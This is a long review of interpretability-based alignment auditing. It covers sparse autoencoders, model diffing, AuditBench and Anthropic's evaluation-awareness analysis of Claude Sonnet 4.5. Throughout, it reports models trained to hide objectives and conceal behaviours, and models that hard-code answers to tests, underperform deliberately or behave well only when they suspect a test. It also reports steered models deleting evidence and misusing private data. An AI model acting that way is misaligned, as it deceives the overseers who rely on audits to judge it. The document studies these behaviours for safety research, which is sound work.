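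The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new problems, and it used the phrase there too, even on some coding questions, particularly those with several parts and a character. Another model built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base never did. The label "hope" described this behaviour poorly, but it led the researchers to the right examples, and the new prompts provided the evidence.

### Choosing features by regression

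If each text comes with an outcome, such as the number of clicks on a headline, researchers can look for features that predict it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) present HypotheSAEs, a method that trains a small SAE on numerical representations of the texts, then uses sparse regression to choose a fixed number of features, typically 20. A language model labels each feature, and each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention surprise get more clicks".

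To test a hypothesis, a language model marks which texts in a separate set contain the concept. The researchers then check whether the concept predicts the outcome after controlling for the other 19 hypotheses. They tested this on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. Of 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, compared with 20 to 24 for a topic model and two methods in which language models propose the hypotheses.

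Movva and colleagues also worked out how accurate a label must be. Let the effect of a concept be the difference in average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts with and without it, ignoring the sign. Then

effect of the labelled concept ≥ effect of the feature − (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / q

where q is the share of texts without the concept or the share in which the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller. For rare concepts, q is close to 1. If a feature has an effect of 0.16, precision and recall must both exceed about 0.84 to guarantee that the concept in its label has any effect at all. Even the best neuron descriptions in the OpenAI study fell well short of that on average.

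The concept may still have an effect without that guarantee, and the test on separate texts can show whether it does. On the congressional speeches, HypotheSAEs cost $1.29, compared with $11 and $70 for the two language-model methods. Most of the cost came from writing three labels per feature and choosing the most accurate. A version that used only the first label cost $0.15 and still did better than the topic model, which cost $0.19. The extra step had some value, because more accurate labels predicted outcomes better.

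Later work has extended the statistics. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) accounts for known differences between texts, such as policy area, so that opposite effects in different areas don't cancel out. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that methods that generate many hypotheses should also formally test many of them. Without a correction for multiple tests, about 3,000 of the 61,521 columns would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

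### Why errors matter less in discovery

Movva and Peng also co-wrote the position paper that recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead of acting on known ones. Peng and colleagues offer reasons for the poor results on known concepts. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a classifier built on it starts at a disadvantage. A simple prompt is hard to beat for steering because developers train chatbots to follow instructions.

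Their main argument for using features for discovery is that researchers can catch a feature's errors later. For example, a feature for surprise may fire on only some of the headlines that mention surprise. Once researchers have the idea of looking for surprise, a person or a language model can mark it in every headline without the activations. An unreliable feature is a bigger problem in a monitor, which misses a case whenever the feature fails to fire on it.

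This is convincing for false suggestions but not for missed differences. Suppose one model gives reckless advice in 10% of its answers and another does so in 2%. A feature that fired on exactly the reckless answers would show a difference of 8 points. If the feature fires on only a quarter of them, the difference falls to 2 points, below the cut-off that Jiang and colleagues used. The difference then never becomes a hypothesis, so no later check tests it.

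The argument also requires SAEs to produce better candidates than other methods do. Movva and colleagues' results support this for predicting outcomes from text, but the evidence is mixed for comparing models.

### A language model as the competitor

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapted version of Jiang and colleagues' method with an improved language-model baseline. Both used answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers clustered similar differences, had Gemini summarise each cluster as a hypothesis, and dropped clusters that didn't point clearly to one of the models being compared.

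They tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts with a judge that didn't know which model each hypothesis favoured:

frequency = pairs of answers in which the property appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the judge picks the predicted model / pairs in which the property appears

It is important to measure how often a property appears separately from how reliably it points to the right model, because a single difference score combines them. A property that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model gives a difference of 10 points, and so does one that appears in every pair but points to the right model only 55% of the time.

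| Models compared | Both methods found | Only the baseline found | Only the SAE method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers, false statements | Aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B before and after training to assume a female user | Shorter and more repetitive answers | False statements | Patterns in where text ends |
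| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings | – | More mathematical notation |

The two methods produced hypotheses with similar frequency and accuracy overall. On the Gemini versions, where the differences were subtler, the SAE hypotheses were more accurate on average (72% against 63%). The baseline's hypotheses were more general. On a scale from 1 (single words) to 5 (broad behaviour), their average ratings were 3.8 to 4.3, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the SAE hypotheses. For example, one baseline hypothesis was that the newer Gemini version used tables, while an SAE hypothesis was that it used the characters that draw them.

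Neither method detected the Gemma model's tendency to assume its user was a woman, which appeared when the researchers asked it what to wear to a wedding. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing this tendency. Even on those, both the original and the retrained model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A better list of features wouldn't have helped, because the answers contained almost no evidence of the tendency.

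These results conflict less with Jiang and colleagues' than they may seem to, because the SAE's clearest advantage there was in comparing one model with many others, and Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs. In Jiang and colleagues' two-model comparisons, the SAE hypotheses covered about as many of a model's distinctive answers as the baselines did, or slightly fewer. SAEs therefore look most useful for large or repeated comparisons and for small details of wording. Kempf and colleagues say that neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit on its own.

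Averaging a model's activations over a whole message before training an SAE on them might make the SAE's features less tied to single words. Researchers at Anthropic tried this, and a judge preferred the resulting features 77% of the time as a complete description of a message. They were worse for picking out one message from ten, with 74% correct against 95% for ordinary features, which often name specific words.

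### When labels need to be accurate

A wrong label does limited harm if it only suggests something to test, but more if people use labels to decide which columns to look at. Jiang and colleagues' filter for surprising correlations uses labels this way. If a feature for "dog" is mislabeled "legal terms", its correlation with the "pet" feature will look like a discovery. If two unrelated features have similar labels by mistake, the filter will discard a correlation between them that really is surprising.

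Searching for texts by a property also depends on the labels. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the researchers chose features with matching labels and ranked texts by how strongly those features activated. This found answers that repeated themselves, while an ordinary similarity search found text about repetition. New labels improved the search on texts similar to those used for labelling, which suggests that inaccurate labels had limited it.

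An auditor of loan decisions could use SAE features to find attributes that might bias the decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues' language model proposed attributes after reading 30 applications, but an SAE could process all 2,500. The auditor could use regression to find features that predict approval, then edit those attributes in the applications to check whether the decision changes. The edits are necessary because an attribute like formal writing might predict approval only because applicants with higher incomes write more formally.

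Regression would still miss small effects of rare attributes. If 1% of the applicants, or 25 people, mention a disability, an effect of 4 percentage points changes one decision among them, which random variation could easily hide. Because the disability feature appears in the applications, the auditor would do better to test it even if it doesn't predict approval, by adding and removing mentions of disability in many more applications. For this test, the label needs to be accurate enough for the auditor to recognise the attribute, but it doesn't need to predict every activation.

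## Finding planted behaviours in language models

An auditor of loan decisions knows which decisions to examine. A general-purpose chatbot answers questions on any subject, and it may have a tendency that appears only in some of them, such as adding chocolate to recipes or favouring one country in policy debates. One chocolate recipe proves nothing, since any model will occasionally write one. The tendency is a fact about many replies, and Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, measure it with two rates:

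r = share of replies that show the behaviour when its trigger is present

r₀ = share of replies that show it when the trigger is absent

Suppose a medical model recommends a low dose for 80% of Asian patients and for 10% of non-Asian patients who are otherwise identical. This difference of 70 percentage points is the same kind of effect as a stated religion changing loan approval rates. If both rates were 80%, the model would be cautious with everyone.

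With an ordinary model, nobody has a complete list of such tendencies, so even if an audit finds none, the model may still have some. To avoid this problem, researchers train a known behaviour into a model, check that the model shows it, and give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is. They can then tell whether the auditor's answer is right. Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism.

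### An auditing game with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave human teams a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The target was a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the reward models that score answers in training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the behaviours were planted. In the first stage, the model was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that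 it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to find the objective that explained all the odd habits, not just notice one of them, such as the liking for chocolate.

Three of the four teams succeeded. SAEs were among their tools, and looking at which features were active helped teams identify the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that access to the model's training data was also crucial.

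Four teams are too few to compare tools, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore describes an investigator agent, a language model that questions the target, uses tools and reports what it finds. Researchers can start many copies from the same point and measure how often a given tool leads to success. A single agent won the hidden-objective game 13% of the time and often fixated on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be higher than they would be on a new problem.

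The agents' success depended on SAE features and a search tool for the training data. But the features helped only if the SAE had been trained on the same data as the target, including the documents about the Oxford study, and agents given an SAE trained on other text failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. If so, the result is little evidence of whether features could reveal an objective when the training data contains no such documents.

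### How AuditBench plants and hides behaviours

Testing on a single target model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 targets from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the model. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

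The researchers used two methods to plant a behaviour. In the first, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In the second, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. They then told the model that it was PRISM-4, and it behaved as the documents described.

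Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. The researchers therefore used an automated system to elicit confessions and another language model to rewrite them so that they no longer revealed the behaviour. They trained half of the models on the rewritten replies alone and the other half on both the rewritten replies and the original confessions, which were marked as examples to avoid. The second method worked better. After this training the models confessed far less often, but they still showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents still confessed more often than those that had learned it from conversations.

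### Testing one tool at a time

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the guesses correct. Each of the 13 configurations had 896 runs, 16 for each target.

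The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% with the three best tools. All three were black-box tools in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs, sent them to the target and returned every output. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat (34.5 to 35.0%), so most of the benefit came from the helper.

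Five of the tools were white-box. One showed SAE features and their labels, using Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, which Jiang and colleagues also used to compare chatbots. The logit lens converted activations from a middle layer into likely next words. Two others steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards the kind of reply that begins a confession.

The fifth was an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained on about a million examples, with activations from an unmodified model. Researchers could then apply them to fine-tuned versions of that model without retraining the oracles.

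The table shows how white-box tools changed the success rate, on average, compared with chat alone.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten replies only | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Rewritten replies only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Rewritten replies and confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Rewritten replies and confessions | −3.8 points |

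The gain was on the targets that were easiest to audit. The two losses are weak evidence of harm. Each row covers 14 targets, so the chat-only rate comes from 224 runs and could vary by about 3 points by chance. Honesty steering was much more clearly harmful, lowering success over all 896 runs from 35.5% to 22.3%.

The best black-box tool's results also varied between groups. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, but in 58.0% of runs overall. Because the four groups are equal in size, it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

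The tools also differed in how much the agent could direct them, so the comparison isn't purely between reading a model's internals and prompting it. The SAE, oracle and logit-lens tools took no instructions and returned readings from the same 50 prompts every time, while the helper-model tools accepted a hint from the agent and produced new inputs to match. An SAE tool might have done better if the agent could have chosen a conversation to run it on.

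### A bias against regulation and hard-coded answers

SAE features made a large difference on one target, a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the model's answers revealed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

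Here descriptions of single features led the agent to discover a bias in the model's behaviour. The features suggested a topic, and the agent found evidence of the bias by asking its own questions. Other tools were better at suggesting the topic. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with two of the helper-model tools.

Another target hard-coded the answers to tests. Given a programming problem with no solution, it wrote a program that recognised the test cases and printed the expected results, then presented this as a complete solution. Relevant features appeared again, including one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and reached no correct conclusion.

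Both labels could accurately describe their features, but only "AI regulation" came close to describing the trigger, which may explain the difference. An agent given that label can get the biased answers by asking about AI regulation. With the label about programming formats, it must still think of giving the model an impossible problem and checking whether it cheats.

### Why good evidence didn't lead to success

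Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They told a language model what the planted behaviour was and asked it whether a tool's output pointed towards that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the black-box techniques without a helper, the agent never tried it, so the technique could have improved the results of at most a third of those runs. Without the helper, the agent succeeded only about 15% of the time on the behaviours that the helper version found reliably.

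Some tools distracted the agent. One tool provided 50 summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditor, had already held with the target. Agents that read them asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The summaries helped with a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong. The agent identified this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, up from 17 without them. But on a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 runs to 37. Honesty steering also misled agents, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

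The third explanation is that recognising evidence is easier than thinking of the right hypothesis. The judge in the test without an agent had been told about the hard-coded answers, so it could recognise that a feature for programming formats was relevant. The investigator had to infer the behaviour from the feature. The same difficulty arose without any white-box tool. One target became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy. A tool that can confirm a suspected behaviour may therefore do little to help an investigator think of it.

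### How far to trust the success rates

Allowing ten guesses makes the scoring lenient, because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success. Every target in AuditBench also has a planted behaviour. If a developer used the best tool to audit 100 models, five of which had a hidden behaviour, the agent would make 1,000 guesses. At a success rate of 58%, those guesses would include the right behaviour for about three of the five models, but the developer would still have to work out which guesses were true.

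In a blind test reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified the three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The result gives some information about false alarms, but five models are too few to establish an error rate, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

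AuditBench's main results also come from one base model and a small investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The strongest models of late 2026 can handle much longer and more complicated tasks. A better investigator would probably use its tools more often and think of better hypotheses, which would help with two of the three problems. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the gap may narrow as agents improve. White-box tools might not benefit most, though, since a better investigator would also write better questions for the chat.

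### Models that report their own behaviour

Newer tools try to describe the behaviour in words, so that auditors don't have to work out a hypothesis from a list of features. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained a single add-on (a small set of extra weights) that made each model describe its own planted behaviour when asked. A second round of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. They then attached the same add-on to models it had never been trained on.

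With this tool, AuditBench's standard agent succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, which reduces the lead to one point. The add-on's coverage is more impressive, with at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 targets.

Its main weakness is false reports. For two models that other researchers had trained to perform badly on purpose, 33.0% of the replies described some form of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without this behaviour. One such report should therefore about double the odds that a model is underperforming deliberately. If one model in ten did so, a single report would raise the probability from 10% to about 19%, which is enough to justify further testing but not to conclude that the model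 has the behaviour.

The add-on also did worse on behaviours already present in the model it was developed on. For two AuditBench behaviours, the share of correct reports fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This is an important limitation because auditors often want to know about the original model.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on on a Llama-based copy of the 2025 game's target model. The model reported 16 of its 52 biases with the add-on and 2 without it. It never reported the objective behind these biases, which was to score well with reward models.

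### Describing activations in words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the original target with a natural-language autoencoder. This has the same aim as an SAE, to rebuild a model's activations from something people can read, but it uses a written description instead of a list of features. One language model turns an activation h into a text, and a second turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training lowers

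error = average of |h − ĥ|²

so the text has to retain whatever the second model needs. The finished systems reproduced 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The investigator this time was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original game. With chat and the autoencoder, it could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, it got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the autoencoder's descriptions of the target's activations, some of which referred to the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder's training text contained no documents about the Oxford study. However, the researchers had initialised the autoencoder as a copy of the target, which had been trained on such documents, so it may have drawn on knowledge it already had.

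An SAE trained on similar general text didn't help. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Accurate descriptions of individual features could therefore leave out the fact the auditor needed. The autoencoder had the opposite weakness, since it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

Access to more data sometimes made the agents worse. Those that could search only the early training text, which included the invented study, did better than those that could search everything. The agents assumed that misbehaviour comes from the last stages of training, so they mostly searched data from those stages when they had it.

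Fluent descriptions are also easy to believe when they are wrong. The autoencoder's descriptions usually got the general subject right, but often included false details about the text the model was reading, such as a source the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions at several points in a text were more reliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an activation oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have read the text instead. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a safety test in which about half of the oracles' written answers were too generic to check.

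### The same behaviour with different internals

AuditBench's results varied with how the researchers had planted a behaviour, so the tools may detect traces of the training rather than the behaviour itself. To separate the two, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same behaviour showed it at similar rates, mostly within 6 percentage points of a common reference model.

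The white-box tools still gave very different results. Activation oracles revealed the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then trained new models of a different type on the first models' outputs. The new models showed the behaviour about as often as the originals, but the oracles' success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% when the researchers included the behaviour in a model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. SAEs gave little useful signal on any of the models.

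The two versions of the invented loan model also had the same bias with different internal causes. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual planting methods leave traces of their unnatural training text, and that a student model doesn't pick up these traces if it learns only from ordinary-looking answers. All their models had about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. But a tool's success on one kind of planted model isn't enough to predict its success on another, even if both behave alike.

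Wang and colleagues planted biases closer to those in hiring and loan audits. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 of these models three times each. The agent started with ten answers that showed the bias, which made the task easier than an open search.

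The agent was best at finding the race bias and worst at finding the age bias. SAE features, honesty steering and a tool similar to the logit lens all helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21 on a 1-to-5 scale. The researchers had relabelled the SAE features using clinical notes, a step Ahsan and Wallace had found necessary.

Models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning were much easier to audit by chat alone (correlation 0.79). This suggests that white-box tools are most useful when a model doesn't disclose its reasons. *Pando* (2026) supports this using models with planted decision rules. Prompting matched or beat every white-box method when the models explained their decisions faithfully, but some white-box methods did better when explanations were missing or misleading. The biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in real models rarely appeared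 in the stated reasons, so they belong with the latter cases.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

A tool that finds planted behaviours should ideally also explain natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on surprising behaviours that arose when models answered real users' prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 replies. An agent tested whether the parameter names "max" and "min" were causing the mistake by renaming them "a" and "b", and the mistake then appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

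The researchers turned many such experiments into yes-or-no questions. Each question was whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions first after reading only the conversation, and then with the added help of an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE.

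None of the three tools improved the investigator's predictions. The result was the same for a second target model and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, so a weak investigator is unlikely to explain it. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated this link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

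Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to detect than natural ones because they introduce ideas that are absent from the conversation. For example, if a model's activations contain the idea of reward-model bias while it writes a recipe, that idea stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary detail of the prompt, such as a parameter name, which the investigator can already see.

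This test measures how well a tool helps judge a given hypothesis, but supporters of these tools mostly recommend them for suggesting new ones. Karvonen and colleagues reply that in four published cases where the autoencoder suggested a cause, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle much, but they show why a tool's suggestions should be compared with those of a language model that hasn't used the tool.

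The test also excluded steering and other interventions, and it covered only behaviours that a simple edit to the prompt can explain. An auditor can make that edit instead of using the tools. The tools would be most valuable where no edit gives a clear answer, such as when judging whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones.

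## Checking whether good behaviour depends on suspecting a test

A behavioural audit measures what a model does on test inputs. If the model can tell a test from a real request, it may behave well only in tests, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this. Let s be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, m₁ its rate of misconduct when it does, and m₀ its rate when it doesn't. Then

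misconduct in tests = s · m₁ + (1 − s) · m₀

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80% of audit runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it suspects nothing. The misconduct rate in the audit is 2%. In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate is close to 10%.

An auditor could set aside every case in which the model mentions a test and count the misconduct in the rest. That works only if the model always mentions its suspicion. Suppose it mentions a test in 60 of 100 cases and silently suspects one in 20 more. If it misbehaves in 2 of the 20 cases where it suspects nothing, and in none of the 20 where it silently suspects a test, the auditor finds a misconduct rate of 5% (2 in 40) when the true rate without suspicion is 10% (2 in 20). Asking the model whether it suspects a test doesn't solve the problem, because the question may itself prompt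 the suspicion. White-box tools seldom beat good questions in AuditBench, but here an auditor can use them to look for unspoken suspicion, which questions may not reveal.

The problem became pressing with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the outside evaluator Apollo Research couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its awareness of being tested. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internals before release, in what they believed was the first such audit of a leading language model.

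### Features that grew during training

The researchers had noticed that as training went on, the model more often mentioned being tested. To see what else had changed, they trained an SAE on a middle layer of a version saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about as well on other saved versions. Then they averaged each feature's activation over several sets of prompts, for both an early version and the final model, and ranked the features by how much their averages had increased.

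One set contained invented situations in which an AI agent could gain something by misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The feature that increased most on these prompts fires on false statements and made-up terms, and makes words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. The researchers called it "Fake or suspicious content". It also ranked first on a test of research sabotage, third on one of financial crime and fifth on one of blackmail. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety increased on some of these tests too.

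For the invented situations, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase couldn't simply reflect the model's own remarks about tests. Feature activations barely changed on ordinary documents from the training data.

This comparison needed no list of concepts in advance, but the researchers had already seen the model mention tests. Someone who hadn't might have overlooked the four relevant features, since the same rankings included features for JavaScript code and for colons in data files, and people rewrote the four features' automatic labels.

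When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model to identify tests, the model did not do especially well compared with earlier ones, so the increase doesn't show that it had become better at recognising them. Anthropic suggests that the ability existed near the start of post-training, and that the idea of a test later became more prominent in the model's processing.

The researchers found similar evidence without using features. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they exaggerated the difference between two models' scores:

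amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)

If the older model gives a word a score of 1 and the newer model gives it 2, setting α to 1 produces a score of 3. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in this way produced answers that mentioned tests more often, and often earlier. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 treated a situation as real, while the amplified version described it as designed to apply pressure. This suggests that the original scores reflected some suspicion even when the model's answer didn't mention it.

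### Suppressing the suspicion

A feature that responds to artificial text could be active without affecting what the model does. To find out, the researchers pushed the activations away from 14 directions, one at a time:

h′ = h − k · d

Here h is the model's activation at a token, d is the direction, and k is the strength of the push. Ten directions came from SAE features, namely the four that had increased and six others, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers ran "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." through the model and subtracted the second set of activations from the first.

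The table shows the results for three sets of tests. The fourth column gives the highest misconduct rate from suppressing any single direction.

| Test | Mentioned a test, normally | Misconduct, normally | Misconduct, suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

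On the invented situations, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often, but suppressing most of them led to misconduct rates of 0 to 5%. In one case, the model played an assistant that had leaked a company's techniques to students. It normally refused to destroy the evidence, but with the direction for testing suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal answer hadn't mentioned a test, which fits the idea that an unstated suspicion of a test had contributed to the refusal.

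As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features as strongly as the chosen ones. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved. If they ran each random feature on all 100 prompts, that makes about 1,000 answers without misconduct, compared with 8 or 9 cases of misconduct in 100 answers for the most effective direction. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the highest rates on the invented situations. The result for research sabotage is much weaker, because each case adds 2 percentage points, so a rate of a few per cent means only one or a few answers.

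The researchers also tried suppression in longer conversations, with another model playing the auditor in 50 scenarios. Suppressing either the "Fake or suspicious content" feature or the direction representing the difference between fictional and real scenarios increased several kinds of worrying behaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one conversation, the model trained a content filter on private user data marked "Do Not Use", which it had declined to do without suppression.

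### How much of the improvement was real

These results support the claim that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depended on suspecting a test, but not that all of it did. Without any suppression, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented situations and over 40% of the research sabotage cases. Sonnet 4.5 did better than that even in its worst condition. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved in situations that could just as easily have arisen in real use, where it had no way to recognise a test.

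Suppressing suspicion had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than on the final model, sometimes raising its rate of misconduct in the invented situations above Sonnet 4's. Later training had therefore probably improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on suspicion.

The 8–9% rate also doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave in real use. The prompts were designed to elicit misconduct and resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training. The researchers chose k by trial and error to maximize the effect without making the text incoherent, and a different k would have given a different rate.

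The study also doesn't show that the model behaved well in order to deceive its testers. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but its researchers say this can't rule deception out. They offer a simpler explanation, that recognising a test prompts the model to draw on its ethical principles. Under suppression, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and rarely pursued aims of its own, which fits the simpler explanation better.

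### Damage and other explanations

Suppression might have caused misconduct by damaging the model. In the case of the deleted files, the model acted without first reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. The researchers acknowledge that suppression may have weakened its reasoning. They removed incoherent answers from the analysis, but a model can write coherent text and still think less carefully.

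The random features are good evidence against this with the ten chosen SAE features, because the strengths matched. They are weaker evidence with the four directions from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't scale those to the same size, and some may have disturbed the model more than any random feature did. Random directions scaled to match each pair's direction would be a better control, and so would a test of ordinary reasoning under suppression.

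A direction might also represent something besides suspicion, such as ethical behaviour. The researchers thought it unlikely that their directions mixed the two, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct. This concern is stronger for the "Fake or suspicious content" feature, since it favours the word "fraud". Suppressing it could make the model worse at noticing wrongdoing, whether or not it suspects a test. In the conversation about private data, however, the model did notice the problem. It stated that it was violating the policy and used the data anyway.

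Steering might also change behaviour by changing the model's emotions. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering that model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering towards negative ones reduced them. If Sonnet 4.5 responded similarly, a direction that made it less wary might increase misconduct without changing its beliefs about being tested.

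To check whether the features matter without steering, the researchers collected 1,000 answers from the earlier version, ten for each invented situation. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the four features were slightly more active when the model behaved well. This held even when the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. The features thus seem to play a part in the model's normal behaviour, though they explain little of the variation between answers.

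Suppression would be easier to interpret in a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently when under evaluation. If suppression works, such a model should behave during a test as it does in real use, and researchers can check whether it does. A method that works on a difference deliberately trained into a model might not work on one that arose naturally, for the same reason that AuditBench's results may not carry over.

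### Newer models and a case that points the other way

After Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often recognised these as tests. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, the company explains that it withheld the full results because the model was probably suspicious even when it didn't mention a test.

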